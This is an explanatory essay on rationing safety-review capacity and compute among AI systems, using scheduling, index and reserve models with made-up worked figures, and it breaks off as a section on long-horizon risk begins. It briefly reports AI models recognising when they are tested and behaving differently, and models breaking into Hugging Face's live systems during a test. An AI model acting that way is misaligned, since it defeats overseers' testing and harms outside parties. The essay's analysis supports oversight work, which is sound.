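# Allocating Scarce Compute and Safety-Review Capacity Among Competing AI Deployments

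## What is scarce and who competes for it

Companies that build AI systems, the government institutes that test them and the regulators that oversee them all get more requests for computing power and safety testing than they can meet. Someone has to choose who goes first, usually before knowing how dangerous each system is. Suppose a testing team has 60 review-days this month, which is three testers working for twenty days. A review-day is one day's work by one skilled tester who has the access, tools and computing power to test an AI system for danger. If five AI systems are waiting and the reviews requested for them add up to more than 60 review-days, at least one system will get a less thorough review than requested, a later one, or none.

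Sixty review-days is a realistic number for one month. In March 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, sent one staff member to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, for three weeks, or about 15 review-days. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) calls this the first assessment of a leading developer's internal systems from the inside. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that three reviewers spent six days on site at OpenAI that summer, which is 18 review-days. Other reviews are far larger. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks before publishing a report in November, which is up to 220 review-days. Apollo Research, another testing organisation, is putting a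 team into OpenAI for four months. The team has six people, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, so the review will take roughly 500 review-days if all six work full time. The month's 60 review-days would cover four reviews like METR's in March, or a little over a quarter of the one it published in November.

### Compute and review capacity

Compute means the chips, power and machine time used to train AI models, test them and run them for customers. Much of it is interchangeable. Chips used to serve customers during the day can often run research experiments at night, though the largest training runs need thousands of closely connected chips and can't use scattered spare ones. A company that runs short can buy chips, rent them from a cloud provider or take them from another project. New data centres are slow to build, and there was a shortage in 2026, but a manager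 can move compute between teams in the same company in an afternoon.

That ease of movement also makes compute hard to protect, because a product team could use any chip that a safety team has. When Jan Leike, who co-led an OpenAI safety team, left the company in 2024, he indicated that his team had not received its promised compute because the focus was on launching products, according to The Hindu's *ChapGPT-maker OpenAI partners with AI Safety Institute*.

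Review capacity behaves differently because most of it is people, so a bigger budget takes time to produce a bigger team. LawAI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) points out that the US government typically takes months to hire, while days matter in a crisis. The White House science director, Michael Kratsios, told Congress that people with the skills for this testing can easily earn more in the private sector (FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*). New recruits then have to learn the job. At the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which inspects drug makers and clinical research, training a new investigator can take up to a year, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. GAO also found that departures among the FDA's drug inspectors had generally outpaced hiring, and the FDA said that having so many inexperienced staff limited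 the number of inspections it could complete. An AI tester hired from an AI company may be useful within weeks, but hiring them still takes time.

Nor can a team save its review-days up. Ten quiet weeks don't give it twice as many testers in the eleventh. Strictly speaking an idle chip-hour is lost too, but its owner can nearly always find another job for the chip. A tester whose model arrives two weeks late can switch to a different model only if access to it is ready and the subject is one the tester knows. (The tester can spend the time building better tests, which is worth something, but that isn't a review.)

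The two resources also depend on each other. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that testers often share a single capped connection to a model, so they hit the limit before they finish, even though they have time to continue. Realistic tests are also expensive. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) reports costs of about $1,000 for an experiment in which an AI agent built an iPhone app and about $20,000 for one in which Anthropic's models wrote a compiler.

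A team might turn compute into review capacity by having AI agents do the reviewing. The reviewers at OpenAI tried this in the summer of 2026 because they had far more material than three people could read. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand" (quoted in Mother Jones). This suggests that compute can help a review team cover more material but can't replace the team, though that could change quickly as the agents improve.

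### The three decisions

Whoever controls a scarce resource has to decide which claims, or requests for part of it, to meet first. A priority rule is a stated method for ordering claims. The team with 60 review-days could start with the system that has the nearest launch date, the most users, the greatest apparent danger or the shortest review. Each of these rules sounds reasonable on its own, but they will often give different orders.

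Whoever allocates capacity also has to decide how much to hold in reserve for claims that haven't arrived yet. A reserve is certain to leave less for the known claimants, and any days left unused at the end of the month are lost. Its benefit depends on whether unexpected claims arrive. During a safety test in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No testing schedule drawn up in June could have included the investigation that followed. Mother Jones reports that the investigators first got two days on site, and that OpenAI later invited them back twice.

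The remaining decision is when to commit, meaning when to make an assignment or purchase that is hard to reverse. If the team gives three testers to one system for the whole month and finds nothing in the first week, it may already have lost its chance to examine another system before launch. The benefit of keeping choices open until more is known is called option value, but waiting also uses up days. The stakes are larger with chips because companies order them years before they know what they will need.

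The decisions are easy to confuse because each constrains the others. If a team assigns all 60 days on the first morning, it has also set its reserve at zero, perhaps without meaning to. A team needs a smaller reserve if it can move testers between reviews at a day's notice.

### What delay costs before and after release

Pre-release review has to finish before a system is released, so a delay postpones any benefits from the system. Live review examines a system already in use, so a delay leaves people exposed to any faults for longer.

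Stronger suspicion of a fault makes it more urgent to review a live system but less urgent to review an unreleased one. Let *p* be the probability that a system has a serious fault, *b* the benefit per day of a sound system, and *h* the harm per day of a faulty one, net of its benefits. Suppose for now that a review always finds the fault and that nobody releases an unreviewed system. Each day's delay in reviewing an unreleased system then loses (1 − *p*) × *b* of benefit on average, because holding back a faulty system loses nothing. Each day's delay in reviewing a live system causes *p* × *h* of harm on average. If *p* rises from 10% to 50%, the average daily loss from delay falls from 0.9*b* to 0.5*b* for the unreleased system and rises from 0.1*h* to 0.5*h* for the live one.

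In 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on the user's behalf, and found two security holes. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), an attacker who combined them with a trick that hijacks the agent could control the computer systems that the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on websites, with a success rate of about 50%. Because the product had already been released, an attacker could have found the holes before CAISI did.

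Companies often don't wait for review to finish before releasing a model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations, yet outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one week. A three-person team that took the full 20 days would spend all 60 of its review-days on one model. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026), from the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, argues that companies have a strong reason to keep their launch dates because every week of delay gives rivals time to release something better and win over customers, investors and researchers. It also reports that testers told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether its model Astra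 was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway. When the launch date is fixed, a late start shortens the review, and whatever the testers didn't get to still needs review after the model is live.

"Release" is also a less useful dividing line than it used to be, because companies run their newest models internally, on real work, well before customers see them. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Jake Taylor, who set up the US testing centre, compares the usual practice to testing a silicon wafer only at the end of the production line, which shows that it failed but not at which step (Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*). A model that staff already use inside the company needs live review,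 even if its pre-release review is months away. METR piloted this kind of review in February and March 2026 on AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI (METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026)).

### Who allocates, and what each wants

Company managers hold most of the power. They divide up the compute and control access to the models, without which outside testers can do little. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) finds that the leading developers largely determine what gets assessed, who tests, who pays and what the public learns. Managers want to launch on time and keep their methods secret. But they let testers in because they also want to avoid a disaster and have something credible to show customers and governments. Outside testers have rarely gotten access more than a few weeks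 before launch, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). Testers who depend on the companies' goodwill have to "stay on their good side," as Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios.

Government institutes decide how to spend their staff's time, and most of it goes to models that companies volunteer. They look mainly for threats to national security, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The US centre, recently renamed CAISSI, gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget (ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). No one in the federal government or at the AI companies is legally required to act on its findings (Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*). The officials above it want different things from testing. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* describes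 the national cyber director and the Treasury secretary pressing for more emphasis on security, while advisers including David Sacks warned that overzealous testing could slow deployment.

Regulators want comparable evidence from every company, and they can demand it. Illinois, for example, now requires large developers to commission an independent audit each year, as Charnock, Williams and colleagues note. A rule like this increases the demand for skilled reviewers without increasing their number. A regulator can therefore change who gets reviewed, perhaps a great deal, without knowing who is waiting for review.

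### Why nobody knows the danger in advance

The team's task is difficult mostly because it doesn't know which of its five systems is dangerous. Before testing, it has only indirect signs, such as the previous model's record and scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test problems). *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* explains that these scores can overstate a model's ability, because training increasingly resembles the benchmarks and real tasks are messier. They can also understate it, because getting a model's best performance takes money and effort. Some models also recognise when they are being tested, so their good behaviour under observation may not carry over to ordinary use. Astra recognised tests about half the time, according to 80,000 Hours. METR's update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November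 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to automating AI research are getting harder to measure.

The team has to ration reviews before it knows which deployments need them, because reviews are how it finds out. Teams usually handle this by first running a short test that uses little review capacity, then deciding whether a full review is worthwhile. Under one developer's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), in-depth tests follow only if preliminary tests cannot rule out hazardous abilities.

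First looks also use up review-days, and their false all-clears are harder to notice than their false alarms. A false alarm leads to a full review, which corrects the mistake, but no full review follows a false all-clear, so the team may learn of its mistake only once the system has done harm. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues warn that even reviews of one to three weeks often find only the obvious weaknesses, because testers have no time to design new tests or rerun those that failed. A first look is even shorter, so it can show that a system is dangerous much more convincingly than that it is safe.

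## How to rank claims when their dangers are uncertain

A team that can't review every waiting system can rank them by how much harm it expects to avert per day of review. For each system, it needs the probability *p* of a serious fault, the harm *L* the fault would do if nobody caught it, the chance *d* that a review would catch it, and the number of days *t* the review would take. If the developer fixes whatever the review finds, the expected harm averted per review-day is *p* × *L* × *d* / *t*. This number is an index, meaning that the team can calculate it for each system separately and then sort the systems by it.

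Here are made-up figures for the five systems competing for the team's 60 review-days. A unit of harm could be, say, a million dollars of damage.

| System | *p* | *L* | *d* | *t* | Harm averted | Per review-day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 1,000 | 0.6 | 40 | 12 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.20 | 100 | 0.8 | 20 | 16 | 0.80 |
| C | 0.10 | 60 | 0.8 | 4 | 4.8 | 1.20 |
| D | 0.30 | 20 | 0.9 | 10 | 5.4 | 0.54 |
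| E | 0.05 | 400 | 0.5 | 50 | 10 | 0.20 |

The team works down the index and reviews C, B and D, which takes 34 days and averts 26.2 units on average. It can't use the remaining 26 days, because A needs 40 days and E needs 50. Reviewing A and B instead would use all 60 days and avert 28 units.

The index goes wrong here because reviews can't be split. If 26 days of work on A gave 26/40 of the benefit, the team could follow the index, use its leftover days on A and avert 34 units. But a tester who stops partway may have spent the whole time setting up. With only five systems, the team can check every combination of reviews that fits in the month. The index is a better guide when there are many short reviews, because few days are then left over at the end of the month. AI reviews take from about 15 review-days to several hundred, so a small team should expect unused days.

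### What a first look is worth

The 2% for system A could mean several things. Suppose the developer used a new training method that is harmless three times out of four and otherwise leaves an 8% chance of a serious fault. The average is still 2%, so the table stays the same. But suppose a four-day first look would show which case the team faces.

If the first look shows that A is the dangerous kind, a full review of A averts 0.08 × 1,000 × 0.6 = 48 units. The team then has 16 days left, enough to review C and D, which brings the total to 58.2 units. If the first look clears A, the team reviews B, C and D and averts 26.2 units. Weighted by probability, the average over both cases is 0.25 × 58.2 + 0.75 × 26.2 = 34.2 units, compared with 28 for the best plan without a first look.

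The first look gains 6.2 units only because the team acts differently depending on the result. If the team were going to review A regardless, the four days would be wasted.

A real first look can be wrong. Let *m* be the chance of a false all-clear when A is dangerous, and *f* the chance of a false alarm when it's harmless. If the team always acts on the result, the expected total averted is 34.2 − 8*m* − 12*f* units. A first look that is wrong a quarter of the time in each direction averts 29.2 units, slightly more than the team would avert by skipping it. One that is wrong a third of the time averts 27.5, so the team would do better to review A and B straight away. False alarms reduce the total more than false all-clears in this example because A is usually harmless and each false alarm uses up 40 days, which leaves too few to review B.

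### Ordering reviews that will all happen

If the team will eventually get to every system, it only has to decide the order. A rule W. E. Smith published in 1956 divides the harm from each day of delay by the job's duration and puts the jobs with the highest ratios first. *Elements of Scheduling* (Lenstra and Shmoys, 2020), an unfinished textbook, has a chapter on the rule. *Queues* (1961), by Cox and a different Smith, covers the version for jobs that keep arriving.

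Suppose a chatbot already in use needs a 10-day review, and an unreleased coding tool needs a two-day review. The chatbot has a 10% chance of a fault that does 50 units of harm a day, so the expected loss from each day of delay is 5 units. The coding tool has a 75% chance of being sound and would bring 4 units of benefit a day if it is, so its expected loss is 3 units a day. The chatbot's daily loss is larger, but dividing each loss by the days of review needed gives 0.5 for the chatbot and 1.5 for the coding tool. The total expected loss is 2 × 3 + 12 × 5 = 66 units if the coding tool is reviewed first, and 10 × 5 + 12 × 3 = 86 if the chatbot is.

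The proof compares two neighbouring reviews, with daily losses from delay *w*₁ and *w*₂ and durations of *t*₁ and *t*₂ days. Swapping them doesn't affect when any other review finishes. If review 1 goes first, review 2 waits an extra *t*₁ days, which adds a loss of *w*₂ × *t*₁. In the other order, the added loss is *w*₁ × *t*₂. So review 1 should go first when *w*₁/*t*₁ is larger than *w*₂/*t*₂, and any schedule that breaks this order contains a neighbouring pair that the team could swap to reduce the total loss.

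New evidence can reverse the order. If the chance that the chatbot is faulty rises to 40%, each day of delay loses 20 units, so its ratio rises to 2 and it should go first. Stronger suspicion that the coding tool is faulty would move it further back, because it is unreleased.

The basic rule assumes one machine, known durations and constant harm from each day of delay. Some of these assumptions can be relaxed. *Turnpike Heuristics for Stochastic Scheduling and Control of Queueing Networks*, a report on a Georgia Tech research project, found the rule nearly optimal for several machines working in parallel on jobs of uncertain length, if the scheduler divides by the expected duration. *Minimization of Time-Varying Costs in Single-Machine Scheduling* extends the rule to harm from delay that shrinks over time because of discounting. Fixed launch dates are a bigger problem, because a pre-release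 review loses much of its value if it finishes after launch, so the harm from delay jumps on that day. Lenstra and Shmoys note that adding deadlines, or jobs that become available at different times, can only make a scheduling problem harder.

### When testing changes what the team knows

The index in the table treats each review as a single decision. In practice, testers learn something every day and can stop or switch to another system. In the 1970s, Gittins and Jones found the best way to decide when to stop or switch for a large class of problems, and their method is now called the Gittins index.

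*The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025) explains the index with a game. A player holds a prize worth 10 and can open either or both of two closed boxes for 1 each. One box has a 50% chance of containing a prize worth 14, and the other has a 20% chance of containing one worth 18. Otherwise, the boxes are empty. The player can keep only one prize.

If the player could open only one box, the one with 14 would be the better choice, because opening it is worth 11 on average, compared with 10.6 for the box with 18. But if the player can open the second box when the first fails, starting with the 18 is worth 11.4 on average, compared with 11.3 for starting with the 14. It makes sense to try for the bigger, less likely prize first because the player can still fall back on the other box.

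The Gittins index gives this answer without comparing sequences. For each box, the player finds the sure prize at which opening it stops being worthwhile. For the box with 14, that prize is 12, because a half chance of gaining 2 more is worth exactly the fee. For the box with 18, it is 13, so the player opens that box first. Scully and Terenin describe the method as comparing each uncertain option with an equivalent certain one.

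For a review team, the matching quantity is the highest ratio of expected harm averted to expected days that any plan for stopping early can achieve. A full review of A averts 0.3 units a day. A first look, followed by a full review only if that look reveals a concern, averts the same 12 units on average but takes an average of 14 days (four days, plus a one-in-four chance of 40 more). That is 0.86 units a day, which moves A from fourth place to second, ahead of B. A team that follows this revised index chooses the plan that averts 34.2 units. Scully and Terenin work through the general case, in which a small fee reveals a label on the box and a larger fee opens it, and the Gittins index is still optimal there.

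However, the guarantee fails if the contents of the boxes are correlated, or if the player can take a box without opening it. Both happen with AI systems, because two models from one developer may well share a fault, and developers can release a model that nobody has reviewed. The guarantee also fails under a hard limit of 60 days. Scully and Terenin show that the method often performs well even where the proof no longer applies, so a team could reasonably use it as a rule of thumb.

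The Gittins index also assumes that a project stays unchanged while nobody works on it. But a live AI system gains users, receives updates and attracts attackers whether or not anyone is testing it, so an all-clear from March is weaker evidence by September. Peter Whittle extended the theory to projects like this, which he called restless. *Markovian restless bandits and index policies* (Niño-Mora, 2023) describes Whittle's method, in which the team receives a hypothetical subsidy for every period it leaves a particular system alone. The Whittle index of that system is the subsidy at which reviewing it and leaving it alone are equally good. The team calculates this index for each system and reviews as many as it can, starting with the highest. If a system doesn't change while it waits, its Whittle index is the same as its Gittins index.

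Whittle derived this rule by requiring the team to stay within its capacity only on average, so it could review too many systems one week and too few the next. A real team can't exceed its capacity in any week, so the rule is only an approximation. For some systems the index doesn't exist, because raising the subsidy can turn a system that the team should leave alone into one that it should review. Whittle conjectured that his rule comes close to the best possible when there are very many projects and the team can attend to a fixed share of them, which doesn't describe a team with five projects. Solving the problem exactly isn't realistic either. Niño-Mora reports a proof by Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis that the general problem is PSPACE-hard even when every project changes in a perfectly predictable way, which means that computer scientists expect no fast method for solving it to exist.

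A review team is therefore unlikely to calculate Whittle indices. It can still use the idea by raising its estimate of *p* for each month since the last review and for each major update.

### How much depends on the guesses

These methods all require estimates of *p*, *L*, *d* and *t*. The team can estimate *t* from experience, but the other three are mostly guesswork, and the best plan can depend on very small differences in these estimates. Reviewing A and B is better than reviewing B, C and D only if A's fault probability is above 1.7%. It is 2% in the table, and nobody can tell 1.7% from 2% for a new AI system.

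Rare disasters make this worse. Suppose a sixth system has a one-in-10,000 chance of doing a million units of harm, and a 25-day review has an even chance of catching the fault. The review averts an expected 2 units of harm per day, so the system ranks first. If the true chance of disaster is one in 100,000, the review averts 0.2 units per day and the system ties with E for last place. There is usually no record that could show which probability is right. The team still shouldn't ignore disasters, since they may be most of what it exists to prevent. But it should recalculate with the speculative probability ten times smaller to see whether that number alone decides the ranking.

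The people who supply the estimates also have a stake in the result. A developer hoping to skip a review has a reason to understate *p*, and one that can't avoid review has a reason to exaggerate the losses from each day of delay. A safety team that wants more testers has a reason to overstate *p*. System D would overtake B if its claimant reported a 45% chance of a fault instead of 30%, and a reviewer would struggle to prove the higher figure wrong. If every claimant exaggerates, the result is priority inflation, in which too many claims have a top rating for it to mean much.

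### Worst cases and lotteries

One response is to use a worst-case rule, which ignores *p*, the least reliable number, and tries to limit the greatest possible harm. Applied strictly, this rule gives the team no guidance here. Even a full review of A has a 40% chance of missing a fault, so a loss of 1,000 units remains possible whatever the team does.

A looser version ranks systems by *L*, the harm that a missed fault would do. With 60 days, the team would review A, skip E because it doesn't fit, and then review B. This happens to be the best plan, but only by luck. With 100 days, the team would review A, E and C and avert 26.8 units, less than with 60 days. Reviewing A, B, C and D instead would take 74 days and avert 38.2 units. A worst-case rule makes more sense when the team has no idea of the probabilities and one of the possible harms is irreversible. It still depends on *L*, which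 claimants can exaggerate as easily as *p*.

The team could also draw lots. If it puts the five systems in random order and works down the list, skipping any that no longer fit, it averts about 22 units on average. The index averts 26.2 and the best combination 28, so in this example they beat chance by only four to six units, assuming the estimates are right.

Random selection has advantages that total doesn't include. A developer can't avoid a review by understating risks in its report if the report doesn't affect the draw. Random reviews also show how often systems that looked safe turn out to have faults. A team that reviews only suspicious systems will never learn this. Random reviews are therefore one of the few ways to find systems wrongly judged safe before they do harm. One objection is that a team with 60 days may use 50 of them to review E.

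As a compromise, a team could use the index for most of its time and pick one short review a month by lot. It could also draw lots only between systems whose scores are too close to separate, as some US states planned to do when patients tied for a ventilator. Niño-Mora traces the study of these problems back to Thompson, who studied how to divide patients between two treatments when it wasn't known which was better. In Thompson sampling, each option's chance of selection equals the probability, given the evidence so far, that it's the best. Applied to reviews, this would favour the systems that look most worth reviewing but occasionally select others.

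### How a priority score did in the pandemic

Nobody has yet checked an AI review ranking against what the systems went on to do. Hospitals faced a similar ranking problem when they feared running out of ventilators during the Covid-19 pandemic. Many planned to give priority to the patients most likely to survive, using the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) to estimate their chances. SOFA rates six organ systems from 0 to 4 each, for a total of 0 to 24, with higher scores meaning worse organ function. Of 26 US triage policies in one survey, 20 used it.

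*Discriminant Accuracy of the SOFA Score for Determining the Probable Mortality* (Raschke, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) tested how well the score separated Covid-19 patients who died from those who survived. The study used the records of 675 patients who went on ventilators at 18 intensive care units in the south-western United States. Healio's *SOFA score ‘inadequate’ for triaging critically ill patients with COVID-19* (2021) reports a result of 0.59, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. This means that if one patient who died were compared with one who survived, the survivor would have the better score only about 59% of the time. The result for age alone was 0.66, so age predicted deaths better than the score did, though still not well.

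ContagionLive's *SOFA Score Insufficient for Predicting COVID-19 Mortality Before Intubation* reports two explanations from the researchers for the score's poor performance. Doctors had designed the score for sepsis, a different illness. And everyone in the sample had failing lungs and mostly healthy other organs, so their scores were too similar to tell them apart. The sample was also incomplete because another 297 patients lacked the data to calculate a score.

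A larger follow-up supports the first explanation more than the second. Sherak, Sajjadi and colleagues (2024), in *SOFA score performs worse than age for predicting mortality*, studied 2,648 Covid-19 patients admitted to a Connecticut hospital system, most of whom never needed intensive care. Their scores varied as much as those of ordinary intensive-care patients, yet age still predicted mortality better than the score did, at 0.795 against 0.679. Among 75,601 intensive-care patients from before the pandemic, the score did better, at 0.735 against 0.628 for age. So the score worked fairly well on the kind of patient it was built for but poorly on patients with a new disease. Many guidelines treated a score of 6 or more as a sign that a patient was unlikely to survive, but two-thirds of the Connecticut patients with such scores lived.

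Some evidence favors the score. *Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) Score and Mortality Prediction* covers 320 patients with severe breathing trouble at Henry Ford Hospital and reports a predictive performance of 0.883, which is very good. Only 111 of them went on ventilators, so the sample probably mixed milder and more severe cases, which are easier to tell apart than cases of similar severity. But the Connecticut sample was mixed too, and the score did much worse there. The larger studies deserve more weight than this one, but the difference in results is hard to explain away completely.

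AI reviewers are in a weaker position than those hospitals. They often judge danger using benchmarks designed to measure ability, and the models they test are unlike earlier ones. The hospitals also had quick feedback, because they learned within weeks which patients had died. An AI team could learn from the hospitals by recording its scores before each review, comparing them with what the review found, and checking whether something much simpler, such as the number of users, would have predicted the faults just as well.

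### What risk models can supply

Several groups are trying to replace guesswork about AI risk with explicit estimates. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), from the organisation SaferAI, describes one of the more detailed attempts. The method multiplies how often someone starts a harmful chain of events, how likely the chain is to succeed and how much harm follows. For cyberattacks, this means estimating the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success at each step and the damage per successful attack. The researchers first estimate these without AI assistance, then estimate what a given model would add.

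There is little data on harm that AI systems have already caused, so most of the estimates come from experts. An interviewer picks a coding task from a benchmark and asks how likely it is that a criminal group could develop a particular piece of malware using a model that can solve that task but no harder one. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a level of confidence that the true value lies between them. The experts then discuss and revise their answers, and a simulation combines the results into a range for the total damage.

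Murray and colleagues tested whether reviewers were scrutinizing the estimates by falsifying three of the twelve probabilities that they sent to one cybersecurity expert. He objected to all three. This suggests that he was paying attention, but it doesn't show that the other nine estimates were accurate, and the test covered only one expert.

A model like this can give a review team a range for *p* × *L*, the expected harm from releasing a system. It can't supply *d* or *t*, which depend on the reviewers and have to come from their own records. Murray and colleagues have tested the method mostly on cyberattacks, and they don't claim that it works for slow, diffuse harms such as the disruption of labour markets.

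Murray and colleagues describe a proposal by Wisakanto and colleagues to place each risk in a broad band, spanning orders of magnitude, instead of giving it a precise probability. Such bands probably better reflect what anyone knows, but they leave the ranking undecided. If the team knows only that A's fault probability lies between 1% and 10%, then reviewing A averts between 0.15 and 1.5 units per review-day, which could put it last or first. The team can't use that estimate to place A in the queue, but it can use the risk model to find which step in the chain accounts for most of the uncertainty and examine that step first.

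## How much capacity to hold back, and when to commit it

A ranking covers only the systems that are already waiting. If the team commits all 60 review-days to them, it has none left for an urgent claim that arrives halfway through the month, so it also has to decide how large a reserve to keep.

### Littlewood's rule

Airlines face the same choice when they sell seats. Business travellers tend to book later than holidaymakers and pay more. An airline that sells every seat to the first people who ask will turn business travellers away, but one that saves too many will fly with empty seats. In 1972, Littlewood, of the British airline BOAC, proposed that an airline should keep selling cheap seats as long as the cheap fare is more than it can expect to earn by saving the seat.

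Suppose the review team has plenty of ordinary work that averts 0.54 units of harm per day, the figure for system D in the earlier table, and that urgent work averts 2.0 units per day. Let *U* be the number of days urgent work will need. If the team has already reserved *x* days, reserving one more helps only if *U* exceeds *x*, so that day is worth 2.0 × P(*U* > *x*) in the reserve and 0.54 in ordinary work. The team should therefore keep adding days to the reserve until P(*U* > *x*) falls to 0.54/2.0, which is 0.27.

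If urgent claims are equally likely to need any number of days from 0 to 40, then P(*U* > *x*) = 1 − *x*/40. The first day in the reserve will almost certainly be needed, the twentieth has about an even chance of being needed, and the fortieth has almost none. The probability falls to 0.27 at 29.2 days, so the team should hold back about 29 of its 60 days.

| Days held back | Harm averted by urgent work | By ordinary work | Total | Average days unused |
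|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 32.4 | 32.4 | 0 |
| 20 | 30.0 | 21.6 | 51.6 | 5 |
| 29 | 37.0 | 16.7 | 53.7 | 10.5 |
| 40 | 40.0 | 10.8 | 50.8 | 20 |

The total changes little between 20 and 40 days, so the team doesn't need to calculate the reserve exactly. Even the right reserve will look wasteful in most months. When the team holds back 29 days, some go unused in almost three months out of four, and a manager who sees idle testers will want to cut the reserve. It runs out in the other months, but neither a surplus nor a shortage in a given month shows that 29 was the wrong number.

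### When a smaller reserve is enough

The right size for the reserve depends heavily on how often urgent claims arrive. If half of all months have none and the other half are as before, each reserved day is half as likely to be needed, and the reserve falls to about 18 days. If only one month in four has any, the team should hold back nothing, even though urgent work is still nearly four times as valuable as ordinary work, because even the first reserved day would have only a 25% chance of being needed, below the 27% required to justify holding it.

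A team that misjudges this frequency can do worse than one with no reserve. If it holds back 29 days when urgent claims come in only one month in four, it averts about 26 units on average, compared with 32.4 if it filled the month with ordinary work. An airline can estimate demand from thousands of past flights, but a testing team may have only a year or two of records, from a period when both the models and the incidents were changing quickly, so its estimate of *U* is mostly a guess.

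The reserve can also be smaller if the team can borrow testers. Suppose another team will lend them at a day's notice, but each borrowed day interrupts work worth 0.9 units. A day in the reserve then saves only 0.9 units when an urgent claim needs it, because the team could have borrowed a day instead. The ratio rises to 0.54/0.9, or 0.6, and the reserve falls to 16 days.

The team may give up the least by borrowing time from its own ordinary reviews. If testers can pause an ordinary review, deal with the urgent claim and pick up where they left off, the only loss from each urgent day is the 0.54 units of ordinary work it displaces, and the team needs no idle reserve. This works for reviews with no deadline and little set-up, but works badly for a pre-release review a week before launch.

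*An Airline Seat Management Model for a Single Leg Route* explains that rules like Littlewood's assume cheap bookings come first. They often do, and many airlines reinforce this by selling cheap tickets only in advance, which stops business travellers from buying them. A review team can't separate its claimants this way, since any of them can call a claim urgent without penalty. The reserve won't last long unless someone other than the claimant decides what counts as urgent.

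Unlike an airline seat, which stays available until the plane leaves, an unused review-day expires that evening. The team could do its ordinary reviews first and leave the last 29 review-days open, which for three testers is roughly the second half of the month. That only helps if urgent claims can wait until then. Otherwise, the team has to hold back part of every week, and some of that time will go unused.

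### Waiting for news before committing

A team keeps a reserve for claims that nobody has made yet, but it may also want to hold capacity back from a claim it already knows about because it expects to learn more. The economists Arrow and Fisher analysed this kind of choice for wilderness land in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). A landowner who builds on a valley can't restore it later, but one who waits can still build next year. If people will know more by then about what the valley is worth, waiting has an extra value that a simple comparison of average costs and benefits leaves out. Arrow and Fisher called this quasi-option value, and Henry published a similar argument the same year under the name option value. Waiting has this value even if the landowner doesn't mind risk, because they may make a better decision next year.

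OECD guidance on cost-benefit analysis gives three conditions for this value to exist. The outcome must be uncertain, the commitment must be hard to reverse, and there must be a chance to learn more before committing.

All three can hold for system A, which has a 75% chance of being harmless and a 25% chance of being dangerous, meaning that it has an 8% chance of a serious fault. Suppose that the developer will publish A's incident logs in a week, and that the team will be able to tell from them which is true. If the team commits a 40-day block to A now, it averts 48 units when A is dangerous and nothing when A is harmless, for an average of 12. If it waits, it still averts 48 units when A is dangerous, but when A is harmless it can use the block for other work worth 10 units. The average is then 0.25 × 48 + 0.75 × 10 = 19.5 units. This is 7.5 units more than committing now, so waiting is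 right only if the week's delay loses less than 7.5 units.

Waiting a week could easily lose more than it gains. If three testers do nothing for that week, the team loses 15 review-days, worth 8.1 units at 0.54 units a day. The team should wait only if the testers have something useful to do in the meantime. If A is already in use, waiting also exposes the public to any fault for another week. The team can't wait much longer than a week, because it will have 45 review-days left after one week, enough to review A, but only 30 after two, which is too few.

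The figure of 7.5 units also depends on the team being able to answer the question from the logs. If there's only an even chance that it can, and it would review A anyway if it couldn't, waiting is worth half as much, or 3.75 units.

Better still, the team may be able to make the commitment easier to reverse. If it can stop the review of A partway, it can start today and switch to the other work if the logs show no problem with A. With any leftover days spent on ordinary work, this plan averts about 24 units, compared with about 23 for committing to A for the whole 40 days and about 22 for waiting with idle testers.

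Arrow and Fisher assumed that the information would arrive with time, whatever the landowner decided. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, calls this independent learning. The assumption fits logs a developer has promised to publish, or test results due from another institute. But much of what we learn about an AI system comes from testing it, and in that case a team that waits learns nothing. It would do better to spend a few days on initial tests.

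Waiting may also have irreversible effects. The OECD points out that both the costs of acting and the benefits lost by not acting can be permanent. While the team keeps its choice open, A's developer may launch the system, and a later review can't undo harm users have already suffered.

### Preparing for a danger with no date

The same question comes up on a much longer timescale for people who work on existential risks that may be decades away. These are threats that could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord addressed the question in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), an essay for the Global Priorities Project.

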